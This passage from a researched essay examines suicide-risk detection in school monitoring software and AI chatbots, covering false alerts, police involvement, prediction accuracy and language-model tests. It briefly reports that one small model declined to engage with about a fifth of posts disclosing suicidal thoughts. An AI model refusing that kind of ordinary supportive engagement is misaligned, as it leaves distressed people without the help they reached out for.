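Gaggle, one of the most widely used products, covers more than 5.8 million pupils in over 1,500 districts. Cai (2026) explains in *Beyond the Classroom* that a school gives the company access to its Google or Microsoft accounts, and the software scans emails, documents, chats and images for signs of self-harm, violence, bullying or drugs. Human moderators review what it flags and sort it into three levels. The most serious level covers imminent threats, including suicide. Gaggle calls school officials about these immediately and may contact the police if it cannot reach an administrator. Critics say that the moderators are low-paid contractors who must review hundreds of incidents an hour, which would leave them a few seconds for each.

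The monitoring is tied to a pupil's account, so it continues at night, at home and on her own phone if she logs in there. If Ana were 15 and wrote her letter in a school document, Gaggle could flag it before she sent it to anyone.

Other companies offer much the same service. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, searched a database of government contracts and an index of education products, and found 14 companies that sell schools monitoring services linked to named pupils. Two coders then recorded what each company described on its website in the first half of 2024.

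| Feature described on the website | Companies, out of 14 |
|---|---:|
| Automated scanning | 14 |
| Monitoring outside school at any hour | 12 |
| Alerts to school staff after hours | 10 |
| Human review of automated alerts | 6 |
| Monitoring of some personal accounts | 6 |
| Monitoring of some pupil-owned phones or computers | 5 |
| "Risk" or "wellness" scores for individual pupils | 4 |
| Contact with the police after hours "as needed" | 2 |

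These counts come from company websites, so they show what companies advertise, which may differ from what schools switch on. They also probably contain at least one error, since O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the companies without human review, but Cai and local reporters in Kansas both describe its moderators.

American schools can allow this monitoring without identifying the significant threat that FERPA's emergency exception requires. Cai explains that schools share pupils' data with contractors under a separate exception for "school officials", without asking parents.

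Refusing monitoring can be expensive for families. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, wrote in Time that many districts require consent to monitoring before a pupil can use a school laptop, and families who refuse have to supply their own. Pupils who have no other computer also do more of their private writing on monitored devices.

### Over 1,200 incidents in Lawrence, Kansas

Companies rarely publish how often their alerts are wrong. The most detailed public figures come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the school district began using Gaggle in 2023 and recorded what each alert turned out to be. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports what the Associated Press found in that record. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that were triggered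 by homework.

One pupil said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". Officials called members of a photography class to the principal's office over suspected nudity in their pictures. The software had deleted the pictures from their school accounts, so the pupils had to prove their innocence with copies they had saved elsewhere. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

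The officials thought about 400 alerts did concern something real. That is a slightly better rate than in the invented example of 1,000 users, but Gaggle also looks for bullying, drugs and indecent images, so many of the 400 may have had nothing to do with suicide. Officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If all of those fell within the same ten months, they made up between 2% and 8% of the alerts. That rate may well be high enough to justify a quiet conversation with a counsellor. "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good," said Anne Costello, a member of the school board.

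Gaggle's moderators had already reviewed the alerts that turned out to be false alarms in Lawrence. OpenAI and Meta also rely on people who don't know the user to review flagged conversations, and this safeguard may remove fewer mistakes than the companies hope. Staff in Lawrence could recognise when a flagged item was a homework assignment, but they could not count the pupils in danger whom the software missed, so its sensitivity remains unknown.

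### The students' lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025. They argue that scanning their files is an illegal search under the Fourth Amendment and violates their First Amendment rights. Several worked on student newspapers. Administrators had agreed in 2024 to exempt student journalists from the software so that the students could protect confidential material, but the plaintiffs say the district never honoured the exemption (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*).

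That October, the district told the court that it had stopped using Gaggle. It did not mention that it had replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a similar product that scans pupils' Gmail, Google Docs and Drive for self-harm concerns, threats and indecent images. The new contract cost $14,700 for the year. As Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025) explains, the school board votes only on purchases above $20,000, so it did not vote on this contract.

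Students asked for records about the change. The district replied that the request could involve about 10,000 documents and cost almost $13,000 to process, and months later it had produced nothing. In April 2026, Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that the district had broken the Kansas Open Records Act, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*. She also removed the school board and two administrators as defendants. She dismissed requests for court orders made by students who had graduated, because the district no longer monitors them.

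The constitutional claims against the district survived. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that Vratil ruled that changing vendors did not end the case, since the district had not otherwise "ceased or altered" the conduct the students objected to. If it had, a school could have escaped any challenge to its monitoring by buying the same service from another vendor.

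In June, Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith over the records and called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing". The superintendent had testified that the delay was partly meant to protect pupils' privacy, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*. In July, Vratil ordered the district to pay the students about $113,000 in legal fees and costs.

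None of these rulings decides whether the monitoring is constitutional. A jury trial is due to begin on 4 January 2027, and earlier cases offer some support to each side. Cai notes that one court upheld the scanning of emails on a school's servers because the school had told its students about it, while another recognised that a pupil had privacy rights in personal social media messages. The district says it needs such software to comply with laws like the Children's Internet Protection Act, which requires schools that receive federal funds to monitor pupils' online activity and block obscene material. Cai thinks Congress did not intend the Act to justify watching pupils' behaviour around the clock.

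The Knight Institute sued a Texas district for its monitoring records and lost in March 2026, so people who want to know how other districts use these products may learn less than the students in Lawrence did.

### Arrests and involuntary examinations

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting through her school account with friends who had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to a lawsuit by her parents, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

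Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished this case had been "a teachable moment". But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring anyone who learns of a threat of mass violence against a school to report it to the police immediately, so the staff may have felt they had no choice. Gaggle's intentions have little effect on how an alert is handled once it reaches someone bound by such a law.

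Monitoring can also catch words that a pupil has decided not to send. A boy at Marana High School in Arizona was at home, drafting an email to his teacher about a bad grade. He wrote and deleted several jokes. The last was a mock threat to shoot up the school, which he read aloud to his mother. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) reports that the principal called his mother less than an hour later. His mother explained that it was a joke, but the school suspended him despite his spotless record. The family's lawsuit is before a state court.

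A principal cannot safely ignore a threat to shoot pupils, even a deleted one, so a quick call to the boy's mother was reasonable. The call also served its purpose, because it reached the one person who had heard the joke. The harm came when the school punished the boy anyway. Dunn argues that he had shown the restraint that schools want to teach.

Alerts about self-harm have also led to pupils being examined against their will. In Polk County, Florida, officers told the school board that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary examinations, or about one for every seven alerts. The examinations were made under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities take people for a mental-health assessment if they pose a risk to themselves or others. They may have saved some pupils' lives, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the Associated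 Press that many children remember the experience as traumatic and damaging. The total doesn't include how many of these pupils needed an examination.

Polk County has more than 100,000 pupils, yet its safety officers received fewer alerts in four years than the much smaller Lawrence district did in ten months. The two districts may have used different settings, or Polk's officers may have seen only the serious cases. Either way, Lawrence's error rate is a poor guide to the rate elsewhere.

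### Discipline, the police and outing

RAND's main study, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), looked at how schools respond to alerts. The researchers reviewed the evidence and interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others. In their *Time* essay, they relay a teacher's account that a school suspended a pupil with a mental-health problem instead of sending the pupil to a counsellor.

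They also found that many schools automatically send suicide-risk alerts to the local police at weekends and on holidays, when no staff are available to review them. The researchers accept that schools often see this as the fastest way to get help to a child. It also means that, at these times, an ambiguous sentence may go directly to an officer who has never met the pupil, instead of first to a counsellor who knows her. Interviews can establish that schools do this, but not how often it happens or what happens afterwards.

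In an early survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, 71% of teachers said their schools used monitoring software, Business Insider reported. Critics were already worried that schools would use it for discipline. In a later survey by the center, cited by O'Daffer and colleagues, nine in ten secondary teachers said the same of their schools. Elizabeth Laird, a director at the center, told the Associated Press that the technology had "routinized law enforcement access and presence in students' lives", including in their homes.

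A correct alert can also expose a pupil. A pupil who writes that she is miserable because she is hiding her sexuality may be at risk of suicide, and a school that passes on her words to explain the danger will out her. Jackson (2026), in *Your Kids Are Being Watched*, writes that 29 to 30% of LGBTQ pupils in monitored schools reported being outed by such software, but names no survey. The figure is high enough that it may include pupils who only knew someone who had been outed this way.

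Officials in Vancouver, Washington, accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents when answering a records request from the Associated Press and The Seattle Times. New West Record's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* describes the documents, which included accounts of suicide attempts. At least six pupils had potentially been outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender, or struggling with their gender.

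Anyone with the links could open these documents, because Gaggle did not require a password. It now requires a login, but only after 72 hours. The company says that a school's emergency contacts, who often get alerts on their phones late at night, need to be able to open the screenshots quickly. This helps in an emergency, but it also means that anyone with the link can read a child's private writing for the first three days, even if the alert turns out to be about homework.

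Schools in Durham, North Carolina, stopped using the software after a trial. An advocate reported that a self-harm alert had led to a pupil being outed to their family, and another pupil told the school board that monitoring damaged trust in teachers. The board decided the software wasn't worth the risk to pupils' relationships with adults, which also matter for suicide prevention.

### When an alert brings help

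The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* describes a case in Neosho, Missouri, where the school district's software tracked what a 16-year-old named Madi typed on her school laptop. Her mother, Angel Cholka, did not know about the tracking. One night, Madi told a friend that she planned to harm herself. The software's alert went to the school's head counsellor, who sent it to the police, according to the passage quoted in NextDraft's *Talking Out of School*. An officer came to the family's home several hours before dawn. By the time he and Cholka reached Madi, she had already acted on the plan, and they rushed her to hospital.

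Defenders of monitoring have this kind of case in mind. She was in immediate danger, and her mother was asleep down the hall. A message in the chat or a conversation at school the next day would have come too late. The police visit at night, which looks excessive when an alert is wrong, reached her in time.

In WGBH's *Software flags suicidal students, presenting privacy dilemma* (2016), a staff member at a school using GoGuardian, another monitoring product, describes seeing a pupil's worrying browsing history and alerting the guidance counsellor. The counsellor talked to the pupil, which led to what the staff member called positive interventions. The school had not thought of using GoGuardian for this. Such cases had occurred three times in three years there, and about once a semester in Neosho.

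Research cited by O'Daffer and colleagues found that most parents, teachers and school administrators support monitoring for signs that pupils may harm themselves or others, but that pupils are divided. One superintendent told the RAND researchers that the software can find pupils staff were not already worried about. That matters most in schools with too few counsellors to notice a quiet child. NBCC (2025), an American body that certifies counsellors, sees promise in acting early but wants its members to understand how often such tools may produce false positives.

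The shortage of counsellors also limits how much alerts can help. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, told reporters that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention if a school lacks the staff to respond. A district with a fixed budget may have to choose between buying software that finds distressed pupils and hiring a counsellor to talk to them.

### Do fewer pupils die by suicide?

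*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* reports that the average youth suicide rate in 2021 and 2022 was 26.4% lower in 65 American counties where schools made sustained use of Beacon, GoGuardian's tool for detecting suicide risk, than in 1,236 other counties. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how the rate changed over time in each group, and the difference remained significant after adjustments for region and population.

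The result is encouraging but only weak evidence that Beacon prevented deaths. Districts that buy such software and keep using it may also hire more counsellors or train more teachers, and the pandemic affected counties in very different ways. The size of the difference is also a reason for caution, because the study measured suicides across whole counties, including any young people whose schools did not use Beacon. If the software covered half the young people in a county, it would have had to cut suicides among them by more than half to produce a 26% fall overall.

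The company also has an interest in the result. A footnote in its summary of the study begins "We analyzed", which suggests that its own staff took part (GoGuardian, 2025). The study states that causal inferences are limited, but by September 2025 GoGuardian was listing the finding as part of Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives".

The same announcement estimated that Beacon had prevented 18,623 pupils from coming to physical harm since March 2020. In 2021, Gaggle said on its website that it had helped save 927 lives, though Connecticut Public (2021) found it unclear how Gaggle had counted them. A company can only produce such a number by assuming it knows which pupils would have come to harm without the alert. GoGuardian also reports that Neosho, which once had a suicide rate 30 times the national average, went four years without a suicide. Madi's case makes it plausible that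 the software contributed. But suicides are so rare in a small district that a few can produce an extreme rate, and several years without one can easily follow by chance.

No independent study has shown that monitoring reduces suicides. The RAND researchers found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks, and wrote that no study had followed up flagged pupils to see whether they had been at risk. O'Daffer and colleagues also found very little research on whether the products work.

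Schools could produce better evidence without denying the software to anyone for long. A state that already planned to pay for it could choose at random which districts start a year early. Researchers could then compare hospital admissions for self-harm, which are much more common than deaths, between the two groups of districts. They could also record what happened to each flagged pupil, including those the police visited.

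## How many alerts are false, and could better models fix that?

Researchers who study hospital patients can check a risk score against what later happened to the person, which schools have not done. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies, covering 35 million records, of software that predicts suicide or self-harm treated in hospital. Depending on the outcome and the type of study, the software flagged 45% to 82% of cases (sensitivity) and correctly ruled out 91% to 95% of non-cases (specificity).

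The 82% is probably too high because it comes from case-control studies, which compare people known to have harmed themselves with people who have not. This design tends to exaggerate accuracy. In cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, the software flagged only 45% or 46% of those who later harmed themselves or died.

The share of correct alerts depended heavily on who was in the group. Spittal and colleagues calculated this share for software slightly better than the average they found. Among people who had just left hospital after harming themselves, 66% of alerts about further self-harm within a year would be correct. For suicide in the general population, the figure would be 0.1%.

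Belsher and colleagues reported much the same problem in 2019, in a review of prediction models from five countries. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* reports that they found most models were at least 80% accurate overall, but at most 1% of those models' predictions that someone would die were correct. Both can be true because overall accuracy includes the people a model correctly doesn't flag. A model that flagged nobody would be correct for about 99.99% of the general population in a given year.

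### Why hospitals should not screen with these tools

Spittal and colleagues reject using the software to screen medical records for patients who need a closer look. They think it fully meets only one of 12 standard criteria for a screening programme, that researchers understand how common the condition is and whom it affects. It partly meets another, because there is some agreement about what to do after a positive result. But the tests are not accurate enough, and nobody has shown that the benefits outweigh the harms or that health services could promptly see everyone the software flags.

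They also reject using it to decide who gets intensive treatment, such as a stay in a psychiatric hospital. Most people given this treatment would not need it, while most of those who later harmed themselves would have scored too low to receive it. A low score can also lead staff to believe that a patient in danger is safe.

The best argument for the software is that it can still rank patients usefully by risk. In one American study in the review, the 5% of mental-health patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. A clinic with time to phone one patient in twenty would do far better using those scores than picking names at random. But suicide is so rare, even among these patients, that only about 0.3% of the flags preceded a death, which makes a flag a very poor reason to detain anyone.

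### Bayes' rule and 800 million users

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, explains why the same software can be right two-thirds of the time in one group and once in a thousand times in another. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity. In a group of *N* people, *bN* are at risk, and the detector flags *sbN* of them. It also wrongly flags (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)*N* of the others. When the correct flags are divided by all the flags, *N* cancels out:

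positive predictive value = *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)]

Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives a version that is easier to use:

correct flags / false flags = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*s* / (1 − *t*)]

The likelihood ratio measures how many times more often the detector flags someone at risk than someone who is not. Spittal and colleagues found average ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. If one person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, a ratio of 10 turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into about 1 to 1,000. The ratio would have to be about 10,000 before half the alerts were correct.

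People write about suicide much more often than they die by it, so a detector that looks for suicidal statements is more likely to be right when it raises an alert than an equally accurate one that predicts deaths. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% applies to an assistant of that size, 1.2 million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% would flag 1.08 million of them. The number of false alerts would depend on its specificity.

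| Specificity | Correct alerts per week | False alerts per week | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 1,080,000 | 39,940,000 | 3% |
| 99% | 1,080,000 | 7,988,000 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,080,000 | 798,800 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,080,000 | 79,880 | 93% |

An improvement from 99% to 99.9% removes over seven million false alerts a week. Better models could therefore help a great deal if the company only wants to know what someone has written.

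Requiring more evidence for each flag also raises specificity, but it means missing more cases, so OpenAI accepts some false positives. OpenAI found that when its safeguards failed to block dangerous content, a classifier had usually rated the content as less serious than it was, and it adjusted the thresholds in response.

The 0.15% figure is uncertain. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, since small differences in method have a large effect on measurements of something so rare. A tool with a specificity of 99.9% would flag 800,000 of these users even if none had written about suicide.

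It also matters whether the specificity refers to people or to messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that base rate, if a detector had 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, about 31% of the messages it flagged would contain such signs, not 57%. A person who sent 100 harmless messages in a week would have almost a 10% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. In practice they would not be, because someone who makes dark jokes might set off the detector every evening, while someone who asks for recipes might never do so.

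### Recognising a statement, judging danger and predicting an act

Whether an alert is false depends on whether the detector is meant to recognise a suicidal statement, identify a writer in immediate danger, or predict a suicidal act. Detectors are much better at recognising statements than at predicting acts. In the random sample of 600 conversations with the chatbot Ash, the detector that Stamatis and colleagues tested had a likelihood ratio of about 119 for recognising suicidal thoughts or self-harm, compared with about 10 for hospital software that predicts acts. The estimate of 119 is based on only six real cases, and most of the paper's authors work for the company that makes Ash. The base rate was also high, at 1%, as expected for a mental health chatbot. At ChatGPT's estimated rate of 0.15%, only about 15% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

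Even a detector that recognized suicidal planning perfectly would predict deaths poorly. Suppose it flagged all 1.2 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning each week, and nobody else. If the assistant's 800 million users died by suicide at the general rate of 0.01% a year, about 80,000 would die in a year, or roughly 1,540 a week. Even if all of them had shown such signs to the assistant in the week they died, only one alert in about 780 would concern someone who died that week. If the same 1.2 million people were flagged all year, and everyone who died was among them, 7% of those flagged would die within the year. The real share would be lower, because different people would be flagged in different weeks. The detector would predict suicide attempts better, because they are more common than deaths.

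Present danger is harder to recognise than a statement, because much of the evidence for it lies outside the message. A clinician would want to know whether Ana was alone, had been drinking or had a plan. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review of 11 studies, found that chatbots' responses agreed adequately with experts when the risk was very low or very high, but consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between. Companies most need help with those intermediate cases, when they are choosing between a message in the chat and a call to someone else.

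### Tests of language models

Language models now do fairly well with explicit statements. For *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), mental-health professionals labeled 600 Reddit posts for suicidal thoughts, self-harm and several kinds of abuse, and marked whether each problem was current or past. Claude Sonnet 4 matched their labels exactly for 82.2% of the posts and GPT-5 for 81.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 78.2%, not counting 14 posts that a content filter blocked. This measure is strict, since a model that identifies the abuse but gets the timing wrong fails. But a psychologist rechecked 131 of the human labels because GPT and Claude models had disagreed with them, which may have raised those models' scores.

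The models struggled to distinguish passive suicidal thoughts (a wish to be dead without a clear plan or intent) from active ones (explicit intent or preparation). One person wrote that they hoped to die in their sleep. The clinicians labelled this passive, GPT-5 labelled it active, and Claude gave both labels. Trained people can usually make the distinction. In a trial round of 60 posts, two annotators agreed almost completely on which showed current active or passive thoughts. If a company reserved wellness checks for active suicidal thoughts, GPT-5's mistake could send the police to someone who needed a conversation.

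Models also make the opposite mistake and miss people who speak indirectly. *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration* (Keskin, Park and Bozkurt, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 60 clinical vignettes that ranged from ordinary distress to imminent risk. The model offered more crisis information as the risk rose, but failed to recognise suicidal thoughts in an ambiguous vignette. Hanson describes a test in which a user told a chatbot they had been wondering about death lately, though not about how or when. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis information.

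*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,046 messages. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 rarely gave harmful answers, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often. All five handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly. Another language model graded most of the answers, after the researchers had compared its grades with those of experts.

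There are good reasons to expect progress. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review published in August 2026, found that chatbots respond much better than earlier versions to explicit statements by simulated teenagers. Some models can also interpret language that simpler software misses. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user of Ash who had invented a private code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. Ash's safety classifier did not react to the coded messages, but Ash's conversational model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

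A better model helps only if the product around it uses what the model has recognised. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and gave each to ChatGPT Health 16 times, varying details such as race and sex. A banner with the 988 crisis line number appeared for only four of the 14 descriptions. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not considered a method of suicide than for patients who had.

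For one patient, a 27-year-old man, the banner appeared all 16 times when the description gave only his symptoms and history, and never when it also gave his normal blood-test results. Yet every time, the written answer told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians who set the standard considered acceptable. This suggests that something other than the model's judgement of urgency controlled the banner. Lowering the threshold would not fix such a fault, because it would leave patients ranked in the wrong order.

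A model that recognises suicidal thoughts may still reply badly. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models posts by people who had disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Phi-4-mini, a small model, declined to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, but most of the other models rarely declined. Depending on the model, 18% to 64% of replies to Reddit posts had at least one serious fault, most often ignoring what the person had disclosed. When the researchers told the models what the posts were about, in effect doing the detection for them, the models engaged more often, but their replies were not reliably safer. Instructions written with clinicians improved both engagement and safety.

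### Can better models predict what someone will do?

Progress has been slower in prediction. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* compares simple and far more complex models on the records of mental-health patients. Of the 1% of visits that a simple model scored highest, 10.4% were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days, compared with 11.1% for the most complex model. Sensitivity rose from 16% to 18%.

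Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They identified five models that performed well on patients other than those used to build them, and attributed much of the field's poor record to weak methods and unvalidated models. But by Bayes' rule, most of a validated model's alerts can still be false if the outcome is rare enough.

An AI assistant might do better than any of these models because it has access to users' conversations. The studies pooled by Spittal and colleagues relied mainly on medical records, insurance claims and registries, which contain diagnoses and prescriptions but not conversations. To find out whether conversations would improve prediction, researchers would have to link them to hospital and death records, which would itself require extensive access to private messages.

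Even a model that understood Ana's words perfectly would have some difficulty predicting what she will do. That may depend on whether her sister rings the next day or whether the landlord evicts her, and her message can't include this information because she doesn't know it when she writes.

Hanson knows of no highly accurate, widely validated method for predicting self-harm outside strict clinical settings. Several state laws on companion chatbots still require "evidence-based methods" of detection. Operators could meet that requirement more easily for recognising explicit statements than for predicting what a user will do.

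### What human review adds

In the example of 800 million users, real cases make up 0.15% of the users the software monitors, but 12% of the conversations that a detector with 99% specificity flags for human review. If reviewers approved 90% of the real cases and dismissed 90% of the false ones, about 55% of the remaining alerts would be correct, but the software and reviewers together would now miss 19% of the people they were looking for. The calculation also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's. This is optimistic because both rely only on the text, and a sentence ambiguous enough to mislead the detector may well mislead the reviewer too.

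Stamatis and colleagues measured part of what review adds. In a sample of 10,000 conversations from September 2025, they had a language model judge each conversation four times and flagged it if any judgement was positive. Clinicians read the 276 conversations that the model flagged but Ash's own classifier did not, and found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 (84%).

For a second sample of 10,000, from December, the researchers required three positive judgements out of four, because the looser rule had produced more false flags than the clinicians could review. The clinicians then received 68 conversations and dismissed 33. They removed many mistakes in both rounds, but their available time also determined how cautious the detector could be.

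Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm for 97% of the conversations, but the study did not follow the users to see who had been in danger. Clinicians agreed less when OpenAI asked them whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, reaching the same conclusion only 71% to 77% of the time.

An assistant as large as ChatGPT would also need many reviewers. With 99% specificity, the detector in the example flags about nine million people a week. Spending one minute on each person's conversations would take almost 3,800 reviewers working 40 hours a week, and a minute is very little time to decide whether a stranger is suicidal. With 99.9% specificity, the same work would take about 780 reviewers.

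OpenAI and Meta describe their reviews but give no figures for how many flags reviewers dismiss or how often approved alerts are correct. The school data from Lawrence are a reason not to assume that those figures would be reassuring.

### People who are distressed but not in danger

Defenders of wide detection object that many people counted as false positives still need help. *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt* reports that most of the patients its model wrongly flagged had many strong risk factors, and argues that they should receive outreach too. Ana might never attempt suicide but still be sleeping badly and worried about money, and she might be glad that someone asked.

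This is a good reply, but it justifies some interventions much better than others. Suppose that 12 alerts in 100 concern people planning suicide, 50 concern people who are distressed but in no danger, and 38 concern people who are fine. The last two numbers are invented. An offer of support in the chat could help 62 people and would mildly annoy the other 38. A police visit might save some of the 12, but the 50 distressed people would gain little from it and might be more frightened by it than the 38 who are fine. In the earlier break-even calculation, these 50 people count as a benefit of the offer but as a cost of the visit.

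Research on cost supports the same distinction. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which contacting and following up patients could be cost-effective using a test with only 17% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, required 36% sensitivity. Patients can refuse both. An intervention they cannot refuse should require an even better test, because people flagged by mistake cannot limit the harm by refusing.

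The reply also makes it too easy to call a detector accurate. Many people who write about death, debt or divorce are distressed, so if distress is enough to make an alert correct, very few alerts will be wrong. A company should state what it is looking for before it counts its correct alerts. If it contacts Ana's sister on the grounds that Ana's life may be in danger, an alert about Ana's insomnia is a false positive, even if she would welcome the call.

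Spittal and colleagues recommend offering a needs assessment and effective follow-up care to every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm, regardless of their risk score. That is possible because these patients are relatively few and a clinician is already seeing them. An AI assistant's provider cannot assess 800 million people, but it can make a crisis line easy for all of them to find without drawing a conclusion about any of them.

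## What happens to people after an alert, and to those who fear one?

An alert can lead to anything from a crisis line number on the screen to an involuntary hospital stay. In between, a friend may call, a parent may step in or the police may visit. Researchers have studied most of these responses, but almost always in people identified by some means other than a chatbot.

### Help that a person can refuse

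If the assistant shows Ana a crisis line number, she can call it, ignore it or go back to her letter. The American 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline has received more than 23 million calls, texts and chats since July 2022, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026). Most people who contact such a line need nothing more forceful than that. In one state described by NRI (2025), an American institute that studies public mental-health services, the crisis centre resolved 78 of every 100 contacts by itself. Mobile crisis teams, which can visit people in place of the police, went out to 21 of every 100 and settled most of those cases without more intensive care.

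These figures describe people who chose to make contact, not people who were shown a number unasked. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* quotes the law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh, who argue that pushing 988 at the first mention of distress makes some people feel ashamed or more hopeless. They don't estimate how many. Their argument is a good reason to ask Ana what she means before showing her the number, but not to leave it out.

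A call from Ana's sister is a little more intrusive, though Ana need not pick up. Nobody appears to have published a trial of company notices to chosen contacts. The nearest evidence comes from trials of "caring contacts", short messages that express concern and require nothing in return. In a trial published in 2001, Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom followed 843 people who had been hospitalized because they were depressed or suicidal and had refused or dropped out of further treatment. They sent letters to a randomly chosen half for five years. Significantly fewer people in that group died by suicide during the first two years, after which the difference faded. Later results are mixed. A 2019 trial of supportive text messages to 658 American soldiers and marines found no effect on its main measures, although fewer recipients attempted suicide.

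Safety planning requires more of the person, who works with a clinician to list her own warning signs, what helps her cope and whom she can call. In 2018, Barbara Stanley and colleagues compared 1,640 suicidal patients at nine emergency departments for American veterans. Among those who made a plan and received follow-up phone calls, 3.0% showed suicidal behaviour in the next six months, against 5.3% of those who received the usual care. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap.

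In both kinds of follow-up, someone kept in touch for weeks or years. A notice to Ana's sister is a single message, and how much it helps Ana probably depends on whether her sister is still calling her a month later.

A parent can do more than a friend, including things a teenager doesn't want, such as taking her to a doctor or going through her phone. Parents may be the right people to tell. *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that young people who reveal suicidal thoughts mostly choose parents and friends over professionals. But the same research found that family and friends often feel they lack the skills to help, so advice sent with an alert may matter as much as the alert. It is unknown whether alerts to parents reduce self-harm, or how often they lead to punishment or violence at home.

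### When 988 sends emergency services

Counsellors on the 988 line face the same decision as an AI company, but they can talk to the person first. Under the 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), they must ask about suicide in every conversation. If the person has had suicidal thoughts in the past few days, the counsellor must do a safety assessment. If the risk is imminent, the counsellor must work with the person to find the least invasive response that would keep them safe.

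Counsellors may send emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when someone at imminent risk remains unwilling or unable to take steps to stay safe, or when an attempt is already in progress. They must be able to consult a supervisor at any hour. Afterwards, the centre must confirm that responders reached the person, and a supervisor must review the case, ideally within 72 hours.

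In *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal*, Drapeau (2024) analyses how often this happens. Drapeau works for Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs the line. The table covers calls that one group of centres answered between October 2019 and September 2023, some of them before the line adopted its three-digit number.

| Outcome | Calls | Share of all calls | Compared with imminent-risk calls |
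|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All calls answered | 1,968,317 | 100% | |
| Caller at imminent risk | 66,209 | 3.4% | 100% |
| Emergency services sent with consent | 16,779 | 0.9% | 25% |
| Emergency services sent without consent | 16,402 | 0.8% | 25% |
| Emergency services sent, person not found | 5,578 | 0.3% | 8% |

The last column is approximate because centres recorded dispatches and imminent risk separately. Still, the table supports both sides of the argument about 988. Fewer than one call in a hundred led to a dispatch the caller had not agreed to, but the figure was about one in four for callers in the most danger.

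The decision also depends on which centre answers the call. In a 2007 sample from four centres, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Differences between callers may explain some of that gap, but a person in the same condition could probably get a safety plan from one centre and a police car from another.

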